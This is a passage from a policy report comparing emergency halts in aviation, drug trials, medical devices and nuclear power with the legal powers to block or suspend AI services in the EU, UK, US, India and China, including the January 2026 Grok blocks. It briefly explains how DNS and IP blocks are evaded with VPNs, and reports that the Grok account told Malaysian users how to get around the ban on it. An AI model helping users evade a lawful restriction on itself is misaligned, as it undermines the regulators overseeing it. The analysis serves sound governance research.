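California could halt Cruise quickly because the company needed a permit to operate. Regulators of aircraft, drug trials and nuclear reactors have relied on similar requirements for decades, and they have halted far more than AI regulators have.

### Two groundings of the Boeing 737

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can issue an order that takes effect immediately if its head finds a safety emergency. It used this power to ground the Boeing 737 MAX on 13 March 2019, after crashes in Indonesia and Ethiopia killed 346 people in less than five months.

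The FAA grounded the Boeing 737-8 and 737-9 in 2019 before it knew what had caused two crashes. *Operators of Boeing Company Model 737-8 and Boeing Company Model 737-9 Airplanes* (2019), the FAA's order, cited evidence from the wreckage and satellite tracking that pointed to "some similarities" between the two flights. The FAA treated a possible shared cause as reason enough to ground every aircraft of the type. The order applied to US airlines everywhere and to anyone flying the aircraft in US territory. Aircraft already in the air could continue to their next planned landing, and airlines could seek permits to fly empty aircraft to storage or repair. The FAA held no hearing first, but anyone with a substantial interest had 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review the order.

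China grounded the Boeing 737 MAX on 11 March, and dozens of countries followed while the FAA was still saying the aircraft was safe, as Axios' *FAA grounds Boeing 737 MAX aircraft* (2019) reported. The FAA waited for data linking the crashes, while the other regulators acted because a new aircraft type had crashed twice. Investigators later traced both crashes to flight-control software that could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. The regulators that acted early were right, and by waiting two days after China's order, the FAA exposed passengers to a risk it could have removed.

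The order set no test for a return to service and would last until the FAA decided that the emergency was over. That decision took a 20-month review. The FAA's *737 MAX Rescission of Grounding Order*, signed on 18 November 2020, required corrective action on each grounded aircraft before it could fly. Operators also had to train pilots and carry out maintenance.

The grounding of the 737-9, one of the MAX models, was much shorter. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, a panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines aircraft in flight. The airline grounded all 65 of its 737-9s shortly afterwards. On 6 January, the FAA's *Emergency Airworthiness Directive (AD) 2024-02-51* (2024) barred similar aircraft from flying until operators had inspected them. The directive covered 171 aircraft worldwide, according to FlightGlobal.

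According to AviationPros' *FAA Grounds Boeing 737 MAX 9s*, the FAA expected each inspection to take four to eight hours, but the aircraft stayed grounded for nearly three weeks. Most of that time was spent deciding what a proper inspection involved. According to Flightradar24 (2024), Alaska Airlines returned 18 aircraft to service almost immediately because it had checked their door plugs during recent maintenance, but it soon had to withdraw them again. The FAA approved a final inspection procedure on 24 January, after studying results from 40 aircraft, and Alaska resumed flights two days later.

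In 2024, the FAA knew which part had failed, and mechanics could check it on each aircraft. In 2019, the fault was in software that every aircraft shared, so Boeing had to redesign it and the FAA had to confirm that the new design was safe.

### Clinical holds on drug trials

A company that wants to test a new drug on people in the United States must first apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Under the FDA's *SOPP 8201*, an internal procedure for biological products, the application takes effect after 30 days unless the agency imposes a clinical hold. The FDA can also impose a hold to suspend a trial already under way.

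The FDA's *IND Application Procedures* lists the grounds for a clinical hold, including an unreasonable and significant risk to the people in the trial, unqualified investigators and a misleading brochure for investigators. The FDA can also impose a hold because the company has not supplied enough information to assess the risk, so it does not have to prove that the drug is dangerous. During a hold, the company cannot recruit anyone new, and patients already in the trial normally stop taking the drug unless the FDA lets them continue for their own safety.

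The director of the FDA division reviewing a drug can impose a clinical hold on its trial by telephone. Under federal regulations in the eCFR, the FDA first tries to resolve the problem with the company, unless patients face an immediate and serious risk. It must explain the hold in writing within 30 days. Once the company has answered every point, the FDA has 30 days to lift the hold or give reasons for keeping it. The trial cannot restart until the FDA agrees, even if the agency misses that deadline.

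The FDA uses this power routinely. Its drug centre had 380 holds in fiscal year 2022, the most in twelve years, according to Pink Sheet's *Gene And Cell Therapy Clinical Holds Decline* (2023). Of these, 121 were partial holds, which stop only some of the trials or part of one. For biological products such as gene therapies, the share of new applications put on hold fell from 26% in fiscal year 2021 to 8.4% by the third quarter of 2024. An FDA official quoted in RAPS's *FDA official offers insights on clinical holds, use of AI at CBER* (2024) attributed the fall to earlier talks with companies, new internal procedures and better staff training. The legal grounds had not changed, so earlier contact could probably have prevented many of the 2021 holds.

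Most clinical holds end within months. *Clinical Holds in Early Oncology Drug Development* (Snyder, De Alwis and colleagues, 2022) examined 39 publicly disclosed holds on cancer drugs. Half of the holds over toxicity ended within 74 days, and half of those over manufacturing ended within 108. Toxicity holds cut the market value of small and medium-sized companies by a median of 15%, but typically had no effect on large ones. Companies may be more likely to disclose serious holds, so these figures could overstate the usual delay.

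Some companies never satisfy the FDA. Marc Scheineson, a former FDA official, told Pink Sheet that some trials stay on hold after three, four or five rounds of questions. Regenxbio, a gene therapy company, sued the FDA in November 2019, complaining that the agency had imposed a hold without warning or a reasoned explanation. The FDA lifted the hold two months later.

### Recalls of medical devices

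The FDA's power to order recalls of medical devices is slower, and the agency almost never uses it. If a device is reasonably likely to cause death or serious harm, the FDA first gives the company a chance to consult. It can then order the company to stop distributing the device and to tell health professionals to stop using it (FDA, *Recalls, Corrections and Removals (Devices)*). The company can ask for a hearing or a written review before the FDA expands the order to require a recall. If it does neither, the FDA has 15 working days to add the recall (FDA, *Mandatory recall order*).

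Congress gave the FDA the power to order medical device recalls in 1990. The FDA has used it four times, most recently in 1992, according to *Medical Device Recalls* (2025), a report by Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office. Manufacturers carried out all 3,934 device recalls in fiscal years 2020 to 2024 voluntarily, and they had found the problem themselves in 96% of cases.

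The threat of an order may explain why the FDA so seldom needs one. But the agency also seems slow to press companies. In the only recall it formally requested in those five years, it sent the manufacturer a warning letter in November 2022 and made the formal request nine months later. The manufacturer began the recall in the same month as the request. GAO also found that the FDA lacked the staff to close recalls within its three-month target.

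Many medical devices now contain AI, so their recall record is direct evidence about AI recalls. *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices to the FDA's recall database and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them, mostly over errors in diagnosis or measurement. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of clearance, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared through the same FDA route, 510(k), which does not require companies to test devices on people beforehand.

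Devices with no reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of recall in Lee and colleagues' analysis. In a later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Ren, Zheng and colleagues (2026) found that companies had recalled 7.8% of devices without a clinical performance study and 2.6% of those with one. The evidence for a link was weaker after the researchers adjusted for other features. Problems with how people used a device had a larger but also uncertain estimated effect. If that result holds up, testing before release will miss some faults in medical AI, and regulators will still need a way to withdraw it afterwards.

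### Peach Bottom, 1987

On 24 March 1987, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) received a tip that control room operators at the Peach Bottom power station in Pennsylvania were sleeping on duty. An investigator interviewed staff over the following weekend, according to an NRC memo. On 31 March, the NRC ordered the plant's only running reactor to be shut down within 36 hours (NRC, *Information Notice No. 87-21*, 1987). The other reactor was already off for refuelling.

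In its order, quoted in the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Naughty and Nice Nuclear Nappers*, the NRC said that managers knew or should have known about the problem and had failed to correct it. The agency therefore lacked "reasonable assurance" that the company would run the plant safely, even though it had found no fault in the reactor. California reasoned similarly when it treated Cruise's lack of candour as a danger in itself.

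Under its current rules, the NRC can make an order effective immediately if public health, safety or the public interest requires it, or if the violation was wilful (eCFR). The recipient can challenge both the order and its immediate effect. A rule change clarified that the agency's staff must show adequate evidence to justify acting before a hearing (NRC, 2015).

Peach Bottom stayed shut for two years. NRC commissioners voted 3–0 in April 1989 to let it restart, after the owner had changed its management practices and retrained its operators. The shutdown cost the company about $250 million, including replacement power, according to the Los Angeles Times' *NRC Grants a 2nd Chance to Plant Shut for Napping* (1989).

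The NRC worked out the conditions for restart as it went along. GAO (1987) found that the agency had no guidelines on when safety or management problems were severe enough to justify a shutdown. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1989) found that the NRC also had no set criteria for restarts, though its actions at Peach Bottom appeared reasonable. The NRC had approved the owner's plan, inspected the plant several times and held public meetings. These steps gave the company a way to restart the plant, but the company could not have predicted at the start how long they would take.

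### Biblis, 2011

A regulator with a licensing law and experienced inspectors can still issue an unlawful order. After the Fukushima disaster in March 2011, the German federal government and the states agreed to shut the country's seven oldest reactors for a three-month safety review. The environment ministry in the state of Hesse ordered the energy company RWE to shut down Biblis A and to keep Biblis B, already offline for maintenance, switched off.

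The ministry relied on section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act, which lets a supervisory authority stop a plant temporarily if it breaches the law or its licence, or if its radiation could endanger life, health or property. RWE held valid licences, and the disaster in Japan had not changed the physical condition of the reactors in Hesse.

Hesse's higher administrative court ruled in February 2013 that the orders were unlawful. It found that the ministry had not given RWE a hearing and that no exception excused this. It also held that the ministry had not shown that the conditions for a shutdown were met and had not exercised its discretion properly. The Federal Administrative Court left the ruling in place that December.

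The ministry could have defended a review of all older reactors more easily than an immediate shutdown. Fukushima was a reason to recheck assumptions about earthquakes, floods and power failures, but the ministry needed to explain why Biblis could not run during the checks. The FAA also acted on a suspicion in 2019, but it had evidence from two crashes of the aircraft it grounded.

The court's ruling came too late to affect the shutdown because Parliament had already ended the oldest reactors' right to operate in August 2011. That made permanent a shutdown that officials had announced as temporary. RWE's later claim for damages over the shutdown was separate from the dispute over compensation for Germany's wider nuclear phase-out.

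### The five powers compared

The ratings below reflect how well each feature allows quick action while giving the company a fair way to answer and resume.

| Feature | FAA grounding | Clinical hold | Ordered device recall | NRC order at Peach Bottom | Biblis order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Strong: a safety emergency, even if the cause is unknown | Strong: significant risk, or too little information to assess it | Fair: probable death or serious harm | Fair: no reasonable assurance of safety, but no guidelines | Weak: no established danger at the plant |
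| Decision-maker | Strong: the head of the FAA | Strong: the official whose division reviews the drug | Fair: the FDA, which rarely acts | Strong: the NRC | Weak: a state ministry carrying out a national political decision |
| Addressee | Strong: every operator within US reach | Strong: the trial's sponsor | Strong: the manufacturer or others in the supply chain | Strong: the plant's owner | Strong: the plant's owner |
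| Permitted measure | Strong: a flight ban with safe exceptions | Strong: a full or partial stop | Fair: a stop to distribution and use, then a recall | Strong: shutdown by a deadline | Fair: a three-month shutdown |
| Hearing | Fair: court review afterwards | Strong: talks first, unless the risk is immediate | Fair: protects companies but delays recalls | Fair: afterwards | Weak: none |
| Restart | Fair: clear once the FAA had approved a repair or inspection | Strong: a list of deficiencies and a 30-day reply | Fair: correction of the device, but slow closure of recalls | Weak: conditions devised during the shutdown | Weak: an end date but no test |

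### How well the comparison fits AI

Aircraft groundings, clinical holds and reactor shutdowns work partly because companies need a licence beforehand, regulators can identify the units involved, there is a test for restarting, and inspectors are trained. Some of these conditions exist for AI.

#### A prior licence

Companies already need permission to sell many AI medical devices or run driverless taxis, but not to release a general-purpose model. Licensing gives officials a permission they can withdraw and information about the product before an emergency. An FDA division director can impose a hold by telephone because the division has already read the company's application. An official who first examines a model after an incident has to learn how it works while deciding whether to stop it.

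#### Identifiable units

A frontier model that runs only on its developer's servers can be easier to halt than an aircraft type. The FAA had to reach every operator of the 737-9, while the Commerce Department had to reach only Anthropic. This advantage doesn't apply to open-weight models, because nobody keeps a register of downloaded weights like the one that lists aircraft by serial number and owner.

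#### A test for restart

AI lags these industries most in verifying that a problem has been fixed. A mechanic can check whether a door plug is secure, but no comparable inspection can establish that a model has lost a dangerous ability. When Anthropic was working to bring back Fable 5, no public standard defined how reliably its new classifier had to block the reported jailbreak or which other attacks the company had to test.

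Regulators can stop a system first and devise the test later, as the FAA and NRC did. This approach kept the 737 MAX grounded for about 20 months and Peach Bottom shut down for two years. Developers often replace frontier models within months, so a halt that long would amount to a permanent ban on the model. The clinical hold is a better pattern for AI because it requires the regulator to list the deficiencies and answer the company's response within a fixed time. It also does not need a universal safety test.

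#### Trained inspectors

The EU's small AI Office, the UK's AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are the beginnings of an AI inspectorate. More inspectors would help, but they would not catch everything. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept inspectors at nuclear plants, yet it learned from a tip that operators had been falling asleep on duty for at least five months. An AI regulator would also need protected channels for employees to raise concerns and a duty on companies to report incidents.

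#### What advocates and critics conclude

*Safe before sale* (2023), a report by Merlin Stein and Connor Dunlop for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, argued that governments should oversee the most capable AI models much as the FDA oversees drugs and devices. Developers would have to prove safety at several stages, and regulators would have direct access to the evidence. This would supply the licence and the prior knowledge that AI regulators now lack.

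Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists then both at Princeton, rejected licensing in a 2023 essay. They argued that it would concentrate the industry in a few companies and that falling training costs would make it unworkable, because governments could not stop everyone from building capable models. Licensing a general-purpose model is also harder than approving a drug, because a drug trial tests one product for a stated purpose and the model has many uses. A regulator could approve the model for office work and still miss its ability to help with a cyberattack.

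The critics' objection is strongest for open-weight models and for developers outside a regulator's jurisdiction. It is much weaker for hosted frontier models, because only a few companies can currently build them and each controls its own service. Licensing only those companies would let a regulator stop their models without relying on export or privacy law, but it would not by itself establish how the companies could bring them back online.

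## Can an AI service be blocked or cut off the network?

A government that has no licence to withdraw and no power over a foreign developer can still act against the companies that connect users to the developer's service. Indonesia and Malaysia did this in January 2026, when they blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, over sexualised images of real people. EU and UK laws could also lead to a block, but a regulator would need a court order. Other laws let governments shut down whole networks, which would cut off an AI service along with everything else.

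### Emergency powers in the Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) regulates services that carry, host or search for content. Its strictest duties apply to "very large" platforms and search engines, which have at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The Commission enforces those duties. Three sets of provisions in the DSA could matter in an emergency.

Article 36 sets up a crisis mechanism. The text in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)* defines a crisis as exceptional events that seriously threaten public health or security across the EU or in a significant part of it. A recital quoted by the law firm Hannes Snellman gives armed conflict, terrorism, natural disasters and pandemics as examples. A severe cyberattack carried out with AI could probably qualify too.

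The Commission can require a company to assess whether its service contributes to the threat, take measures against any such contribution and report back. It first needs a recommendation from the European Board for Digital Services, which brings national regulators together. The Board must vote within 48 hours of a request from its chair, according to the text of the Digital Services Act published by the Council of the European Union. The requirements can last three months and be extended by up to three more.

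Article 36 is weak as a halting power because the company chooses the measures. If they do not work, the Commission can make the company review them, but it cannot impose its own. A company could respond with a stronger filter and keep its service running. Even so, human rights groups expressed serious concerns about the mechanism in a joint statement, ARTICLE 19's *EU*, when the Commission proposed it during closed-door negotiations.

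Article 70 of the DSA is more forceful, allowing the Commission to order interim measures on a prima facie finding of a breach if it has opened proceedings and sees an urgent risk of serious damage to users. The DSA's provision on the right to be heard covers final decisions and penalties but does not mention interim measures. A company that disobeys an order risks a fine of up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover and daily penalties of up to 5% of its average daily turnover.

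The threat of interim measures has already led a company to withdraw a product feature. In April 2024, the Commission told TikTok that it intended to suspend a programme in the TikTok Lite app that rewarded users for watching videos. TikTok voluntarily suspended the programme two days later and made a binding commitment in August to withdraw it from the EU. The rest of the app stayed available.

Articles 51 and 82 allow a court to restrict access to a whole service, but only if regulators have exhausted their other powers and the breach is still causing serious harm. For a very large service, the Commission first invites comments for at least 14 working days, then asks the regulator in the country where the company is established to act. That regulator must require the company's management to produce a plan for ending the breach. The regulator can go to court only if the plan fails and the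 breach involves a crime that threatens people's lives or safety.

ChatGPT's EU establishment is in Ireland, where the regulator can ask the High Court to order internet providers to block a service, according to legalblog.ie's *Digital Services Enforcement*. The restriction lasts four weeks, and the court can allow the regulator to renew it a set number of times. It would affect only the Irish providers' customers, so a user in France could still connect. This procedure is too slow for an emergency and seems designed for a company that has defied regulators for months.

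### Court orders under the UK's Online Safety Act

The UK's law gives a court more options and lets it act sooner. Under section 144 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, Ofcom, the communications regulator, can ask a court for a service restriction order. The order can require businesses that support an offending service, such as payment firms, advertising networks and search engines, to end their contracts with it. The Open Rights Group, which campaigns for digital rights, argued in *Access denied* that these businesses could also include hosting companies such as Amazon Web Services.

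If cutting off money and publicity would not prevent significant harm, Ofcom can ask the court for an access restriction order under section 146. The order requires internet providers and app stores to impede UK users' access to the service. The court must find the order proportionate to the risk and consider the rights of the company, the internet providers and users. Each order has an expiry date and must, as far as possible, avoid affecting other internet services.

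Ofcom normally investigates first and gives the company a chance to respond. But it can apply to the court immediately if the risk of harm justifies it, and the court can make an order without notifying the company. Section 147 of the *Online Safety Act 2023* also allows an interim block before anyone has established a breach, if the likely harm is too severe to wait for that. In theory, the UK could therefore block a service within days.

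In practice, Ofcom has been cautious. In May 2026, after a year-long investigation, it fined a suicide forum £950,000 and gave it ten working days to comply before Ofcom would apply for a block. Ofcom had earlier found the forum's own block on UK users ineffective (MLex, 2026). The deadline passed without a public update (Linklaters, *The UK's Online Safety Act heats up*, 2026). In July, Ofcom said it could take no further legal action because the forum had now blocked most UK users (Bennett, *Ofcom says no further legal action after forum geoblock*, 2026). People could still reach it through a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another computer, often in another country.

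An AI company could end a British case in the same way, by blocking UK users without changing its model.

### Which AI services do these laws cover?

Neither the DSA nor the Online Safety Act covers AI systems as such. Whether either law applies to a chatbot depends on what its users can do with it.

| Type of service | Digital Services Act | Online Safety Act |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot inside a social network, such as Grok on X | Covered as part of the platform | Covers what users share with each other |
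| Chatbot that searches the web, such as ChatGPT | Covered as a search engine, but the status of other answers is disputed | Covers content from search results |
| Standalone chatbot with no search or sharing | Probably not covered | Not covered, unless it can generate pornography |

Ofcom's *AI chatbots and online regulation* (2025) explains that a harmful image on social media counts as user content whether a person or an AI made it. But the UK Act's main safety duties do not apply to a chatbot's answer in a private conversation unless the answer draws on a web search or is pornographic. A chatbot could therefore explain how to attack a power station's computers without breaching those duties.

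Agence Europe's *ChatGPT could soon be designated as a Very Large Online Platform* reported the Commission's view that the DSA could cover large AI models built into a service the Commission has already designated. The DSA applies to Grok on X in this way.

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine, describing it as a "hybrid service" that can answer prompts and search the web. According to the Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* (2026), OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply with the additional duties. The crisis mechanism belongs to the same group of rules, so it did not yet apply to ChatGPT in early December 2026.

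Commentators disagree about how much of ChatGPT the designation covers. Stan (2026) writes in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform* that it covers the part that retrieves information but not the chat function. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) write in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the decision does not appear to separate the two. They note that ChatGPT's 159.1 million search users are only some of its EU users, and suggest that the chat function might count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must assess.

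The argument about related systems is plausible for risk assessments, because the same model writes both the search answers and the chat answers. It is a weaker basis for switching off the chat function in an emergency, because OpenAI could reply that the Commission designated a search engine and that the AI Act governs the rest.

### The Grok blocks of January 2026

In late 2025, users of X found that Grok would edit photographs of real people to make them look undressed. Simmons & Simmons' *Grok, generative AI and the UK Online Safety Act* records that the victims included children. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample of 20,000 images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days.

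| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 9 January | X limited Grok's image tool on the platform to paying users |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocked Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocked Grok |
| 12 January | Ofcom opened an investigation into X |
| By 15 January | X announced that the Grok account would no longer edit real people into revealing clothes |
| 23 January | Malaysia restored access |
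| 26 January | The Commission opened an investigation into X under the DSA |
| 1 February | Indonesia restored access on conditions |

Malaysia's communications regulator blocked Grok after sending notices to X and xAI earlier in January, because the companies' replies showed that they relied mainly on users to report bad images. Indonesia's communications ministry acted under a 2020 regulation that requires online services to keep prohibited content off their systems, and it summoned X to explain itself. The Philippines imposed a shorter block later in the month.

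Malaysia lifted its block after twelve days, when the regulator was satisfied that X had put safeguards in place. Indonesia took ten days longer. It accepted a letter from X listing improvements, and warned that it would block Grok again if the company broke the rules. Both governments therefore made restoring access conditional on changes to Grok, but neither published a technical test that it had to pass.

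British and EU regulators left the service running while they investigated. Ofcom (2026) welcomed X's new restrictions but kept its case open. At the end of January, its officials said they could still seek a court order to block X but would have to clear a "high bar" (Figueiredo, 2026, *Grok ban remains on table, but UK regulator warns of 'high bar'*). The Commission said it could order interim measures if X did not make meaningful changes.

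The investigation also exposed a gap in British law. xAI offered Grok on X and as a separate app and website. In an update on 3 February, Ofcom (2026) said it could not investigate the creation of illegal images on the separate service, because users made them in private without a web search. It could only examine whether xAI needed age checks for pornography. The UK government responded with a plan to bring chatbots clearly within the Act, according to CREATe, a research centre at the University of Glasgow.

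It is hard to tell how much the blocks achieved. X announced its main restriction within five days of the first block, but it had begun limiting the tool before any country blocked it. By the time of the announcement, Ofcom had also opened its case and other governments were threatening action. Even after the restriction, Reuters reporters in the United States and Britain who tested Grok in late January obtained sexualised images in most of their attempts. Their results do not show what users in Malaysia or Indonesia could do, but they suggest that the two governments restored access to a product that xAI had only partly fixed.

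### How a block works and why the model keeps running

When someone opens a website, their device first looks up the site's numerical address in a directory, the Domain Name System (DNS). An internet provider can block the site by making its directory withhold the address. It can also discard all traffic to that address, or check the start of each connection for the site's name and cut the connection if the name appears. App stores can stop offering the service's app.

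A user can avoid a DNS block by switching to another DNS server. Blocking the service's IP address is harder to avoid but may also block unrelated websites that share the address. Inspecting connections is more precise, but it needs costly equipment, and encryption increasingly hides the site's name. A VPN can get around all of these methods because the internet provider sees only a connection to the VPN. China blocks foreign services far more thoroughly, but it has spent decades building the system to do it.

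Malaysia appears to have used the simplest kind of block. It applied to Grok's own site but not to X, where people in Malaysia could still get replies from the Grok account. When one of them asked about the ban, the account described it as a lightweight DNS block and mentioned two ways around it.

A block that some people can get around can still reduce a common harm. Many people who made abusive images of classmates or celebrities were acting on impulse, and a small obstacle would deter some of them. Blocks work much less well against catastrophic risks. They mostly stop users who pose no such risk, because someone planning a serious cyberattack has a strong reason to use a VPN and probably knows how.

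Like a withdrawal, a block on one chatbot does not stop other products built on the same model, which may connect to it through a cloud provider at a different address. The developer's servers also keep running, and an AI agent on them could still attack computers in the country that imposed the block. To stop the agent, a government would have to act against the developer or the servers.

### Laws for shutting down networks

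#### The United States

When Americans talk about a presidential "internet kill switch", they usually mean Section 706 of the Communications Act of 1934. It lets the President close radio stations or have the government take them over after proclaiming a war, a threat of war, a public disaster or another national emergency. The President can do the same to wire communication facilities only after proclaiming a state or threat of war, and that power ends no later than six months after the state or threat does. The government must compensate the owners in both cases.

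President Roosevelt used the section during the Second World War, when wire communication meant telephones and telegraphs. Whether it also covers the internet is disputed. The Act defines wire communication to include the equipment and services that carry signals by cable, which describes most of the internet. The argument against coverage is that Congress wrote the section for a few regulated telephone and telegraph companies, and that a court would want clearer wording before letting a President shut down the main medium of public speech.

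In 2010, Senators Joe Lieberman and Susan Collins proposed a cybersecurity bill that opponents called a "kill switch". The sponsors replied that section 706 already gave the President broader power than their bill would. A 2011 version expressly denied the President any authority to shut down the internet. Congress passed neither version, which left the question unsettled.

The text probably covers internet cables and exchanges in a war. It is much harder to apply to an accident at an AI company, because a dangerous model is not a threat of war unless a foreign state is responsible for it. The wider emergency power over radio would affect mobile phones and wireless links, but data centres connect mainly by cable.

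The government also has a procedure for cutting mobile service in an area, known as Standard Operating Procedure 303. Officials adopted it in 2006. After the London bombings of July 2005, authorities had shut off mobile service in New York's road tunnels for fear that someone might use a phone to set off a bomb. A state's homeland security adviser or the federal Department of Homeland Security can request a shutdown. A national coordinating centre asks questions to check that the shutdown is necessary, then passes the request to mobile companies. A similar process restores service.

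The full procedure is secret. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued for its release, but a federal appeals court ruled in 2015 that the department could withhold most of it. The procedure's checks are a sensible model for AI shutdowns, since a false shutdown request could itself be an attack. But cutting off phone service is of little use against an AI system, because it would disconnect everyone's phones in a tunnel or city and leave the system's servers online.

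#### The United Kingdom

Section 132 of the UK's Communications Act 2003 can be used on broader grounds. If the Secretary of State has reasonable grounds to think it necessary for public safety, public health or national security, they can direct Ofcom to suspend or restrict a company's right to provide a communications network or service. Ofcom must comply. Afterwards, the company can object and propose a remedy, and Ofcom can require the company to compensate customers.

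This law could apply to the network company that connects a data centre, but not to the AI service itself, because the Act distinguishes between carrying signals and providing content. A minister who wanted to isolate one model would therefore have to suspend a network that may also serve hospitals and banks, unless the minister could limit the direction to that model's traffic.

#### India

India has more experience with network shutdowns than any other democracy. Its Temporary Suspension of Telecommunication Services Rules, issued in November 2024, let the top home affairs official of the central government or a state suspend service in a public emergency or for public safety. If that official is unavailable, an authorised senior official can issue the order, but it lapses unless the top official confirms it within 24 hours. The government must publish each order, which must give reasons,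 define the area it covers and last no more than 15 days.

A review committee must meet within five days to decide whether the order complies with the law. Section 706 and SOP 303 have no such check, but the committee's members are all senior officials of the government that issued the order. The requirement to publish the order is more valuable, because it lets the people affected go to court. India's Supreme Court had insisted on publication in 2020, in a case about a long shutdown in Kashmir.

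| Feature | DSA interim measures | DSA court restriction | UK access restriction order | US section 706 | UK section 132 | India's 2024 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Urgent risk to users and an apparent breach | Lasting breach and a crime that threatens life or safety | A breach and significant harm; a likely breach for an interim order | War or threat of war for wires; wider emergencies for radio | Public safety, public health or national security | Public emergency or public safety |
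| Decision-maker | Commission | National court | Court, at Ofcom's request | President | Secretary of State, through Ofcom | Senior home affairs official |
| Addressee | Very large platform or search engine | The service or internet providers, depending on national law | Internet providers and app stores | Owners of stations and facilities | Network or service provider | Telecoms companies |
| Permitted measure | Temporary changes to the service | Restricted access for four weeks, renewable | Impeding UK users' access | Closure or government control | Suspension or restriction | Suspension for up to 15 days |
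| Hearing | No express right beforehand | Before the order | Before the order, unless the court acts without notice | None specified beforehand | Afterwards | Official review within five days |
| Restart | End of the set period | End of the set period | Expiry date in the order | President's decision, with a time limit for wires | A further direction | Expiry, but officials can issue a new order |

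### What network shutdowns cost and whether they work

Access Now, a digital rights group, counted 296 network shutdowns in 54 countries in 2024. Most were related to protests, conflicts, elections or exams, so they are indirect evidence about an AI emergency.

Darrell West of the Brookings Institution estimated in 2016 that 81 internet shutdowns in 19 countries cost $2.4 billion over one year, including $968 million in India. He multiplied each country's economic output by the length of the shutdown and the share of the economy that depended on the affected services. A Deloitte study for Facebook in the same year estimated that a shutdown would cost a highly connected country $23.6 million a day for every 10 million people.

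These figures are estimates based on economic averages, not measured business losses. They may be too high, because some customers buy a day later, or too low, because they leave out lost investment and harm to people who cannot call for help. Economies also depend more on the internet now than they did in 2016. The figures are good enough to show that disconnecting a country to stop one AI system would be extremely expensive, while blocking a single chatbot would cost a small fraction as much.

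The evidence that internet shutdowns achieve their aims is poor. Jan Rydzak, then at Stanford University, compared daily records of shutdowns and protests across Indian states in 2016. He found that violence grew more with each day of protest during a shutdown than when the internet stayed on, while the effect on peaceful protest was unclear. He attributes this to peaceful protest needing more coordination than a riot does. Governments may also have imposed shutdowns where they already expected violence, which would make shutdowns look more harmful than they were.

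Egypt's shutdown of January 2011 is less open to that objection because it affected almost the whole country at once. Navid Hassanpour, a political scientist, found that protests spread to more parts of Cairo after the government cut communications. People who could no longer follow events from home went out to see for themselves.

Both studies show that a shutdown changes what people do. In a cyber emergency, it could prevent engineers from sharing fixes and the public from receiving instructions. Neither study shows that disconnecting an AI system would fail, because an AI system would not react to a blackout as a crowd does.

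### The human rights objection and governments' answer

Under Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a treaty that most countries have joined, any restriction on expression must have a basis in law and be necessary and proportionate. The UN committee that oversees the treaty has said that restrictions on websites should generally target specific content, and that general bans on a site or system are incompatible with Article 19. Millions of people use chatbots for lawful work, so blocking an entire chatbot because of one image tool is hard to defend if the company can switch that tool off.

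In *Yıldırım v. Turkey* (2012), the European Court of Human Rights ruled that a website block had violated a student's freedom of expression, partly because the Turkish court that ordered it had not considered a narrower measure. The Turkish court had blocked all of Google Sites, a service for building websites, to block a single page, so the student lost access to his own academic site.

Governments answer that they also have a duty to protect victims. Indonesia's communications minister, Meutya Hafid, described sexual deepfakes as a serious violation of human rights and dignity. Her argument is persuasive for the first days of the Grok scandal, when the tool was producing abusive images faster than anyone could remove them and X had responded only with a paywall. It became weaker once X restricted the tool, because an order limited to image editing could then have protected victims while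 leaving the rest of the chatbot available.

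## What can the Chinese authorities suspend?

China can order Chinese companies to suspend their AI services, and it blocks foreign websites far more thoroughly than the countries that blocked Grok. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the internet regulator, coordinates most of these powers, which come from the Cybersecurity Law and three sets of rules that took effect between March 2022 and August 2023. Those rules apply mainly to services available to the public and to prohibited content, so they are poorly suited to a dangerous model that its developer has not released.

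### Orders to correct, suspend or block a service

The oldest of the three sets of rules covers algorithms that recommend, rank or generate content. *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022), translated by Toner, Creemers and Webster, usually requires officials to start with a warning and a deadline for fixing the problem. If the company refuses to fix it, or if the case is serious, officials must suspend its "information updates" and fine it up to 100,000 yuan (about $15,000). A news or video app can stay open during the suspension but can't add new material. It is unclear what this would mean for a chatbot, which produces new text with every answer.

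The second set of rules covers "deep synthesis", or synthetic media, including software that writes text or answers questions. Article 21 of the Chinese central government's *Provisions on the Administration of Deep Synthesis Internet Information Services* (2022) is the closest of these powers to an emergency halt. If officials find that a service has "larger information security risks", they can have the company suspend updates, user registration or other related services without first finding a breach. They can also act against "technical supporters", so an order could go to the model's developer as well as the company that runs the app.

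The rules do not define what counts as a larger information security risk. Help with cyberattacks would probably qualify. Help with a biological weapon might too, because the same rules use "information security" for duties that include checking content, but officials could decide either way under the current wording.

The third set of rules is the Chinese central government's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023). When a provider finds illegal content, it must quickly take the content down, keep the service from producing more of it, fix the cause (for example, by training the model further) and tell the authorities. If a provider breaks the measures and no other law sets the penalty, officials can order it to make corrections. If it refuses or the circumstances are serious, they must order it to suspend the service.

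The Interim Measures count a company as a provider even if it supplies its model only through an API. A suspension could therefore also cut off products that other firms have built on the model. The measures do not apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so officials cannot use them to stop a training run or a company's internal use of a model.

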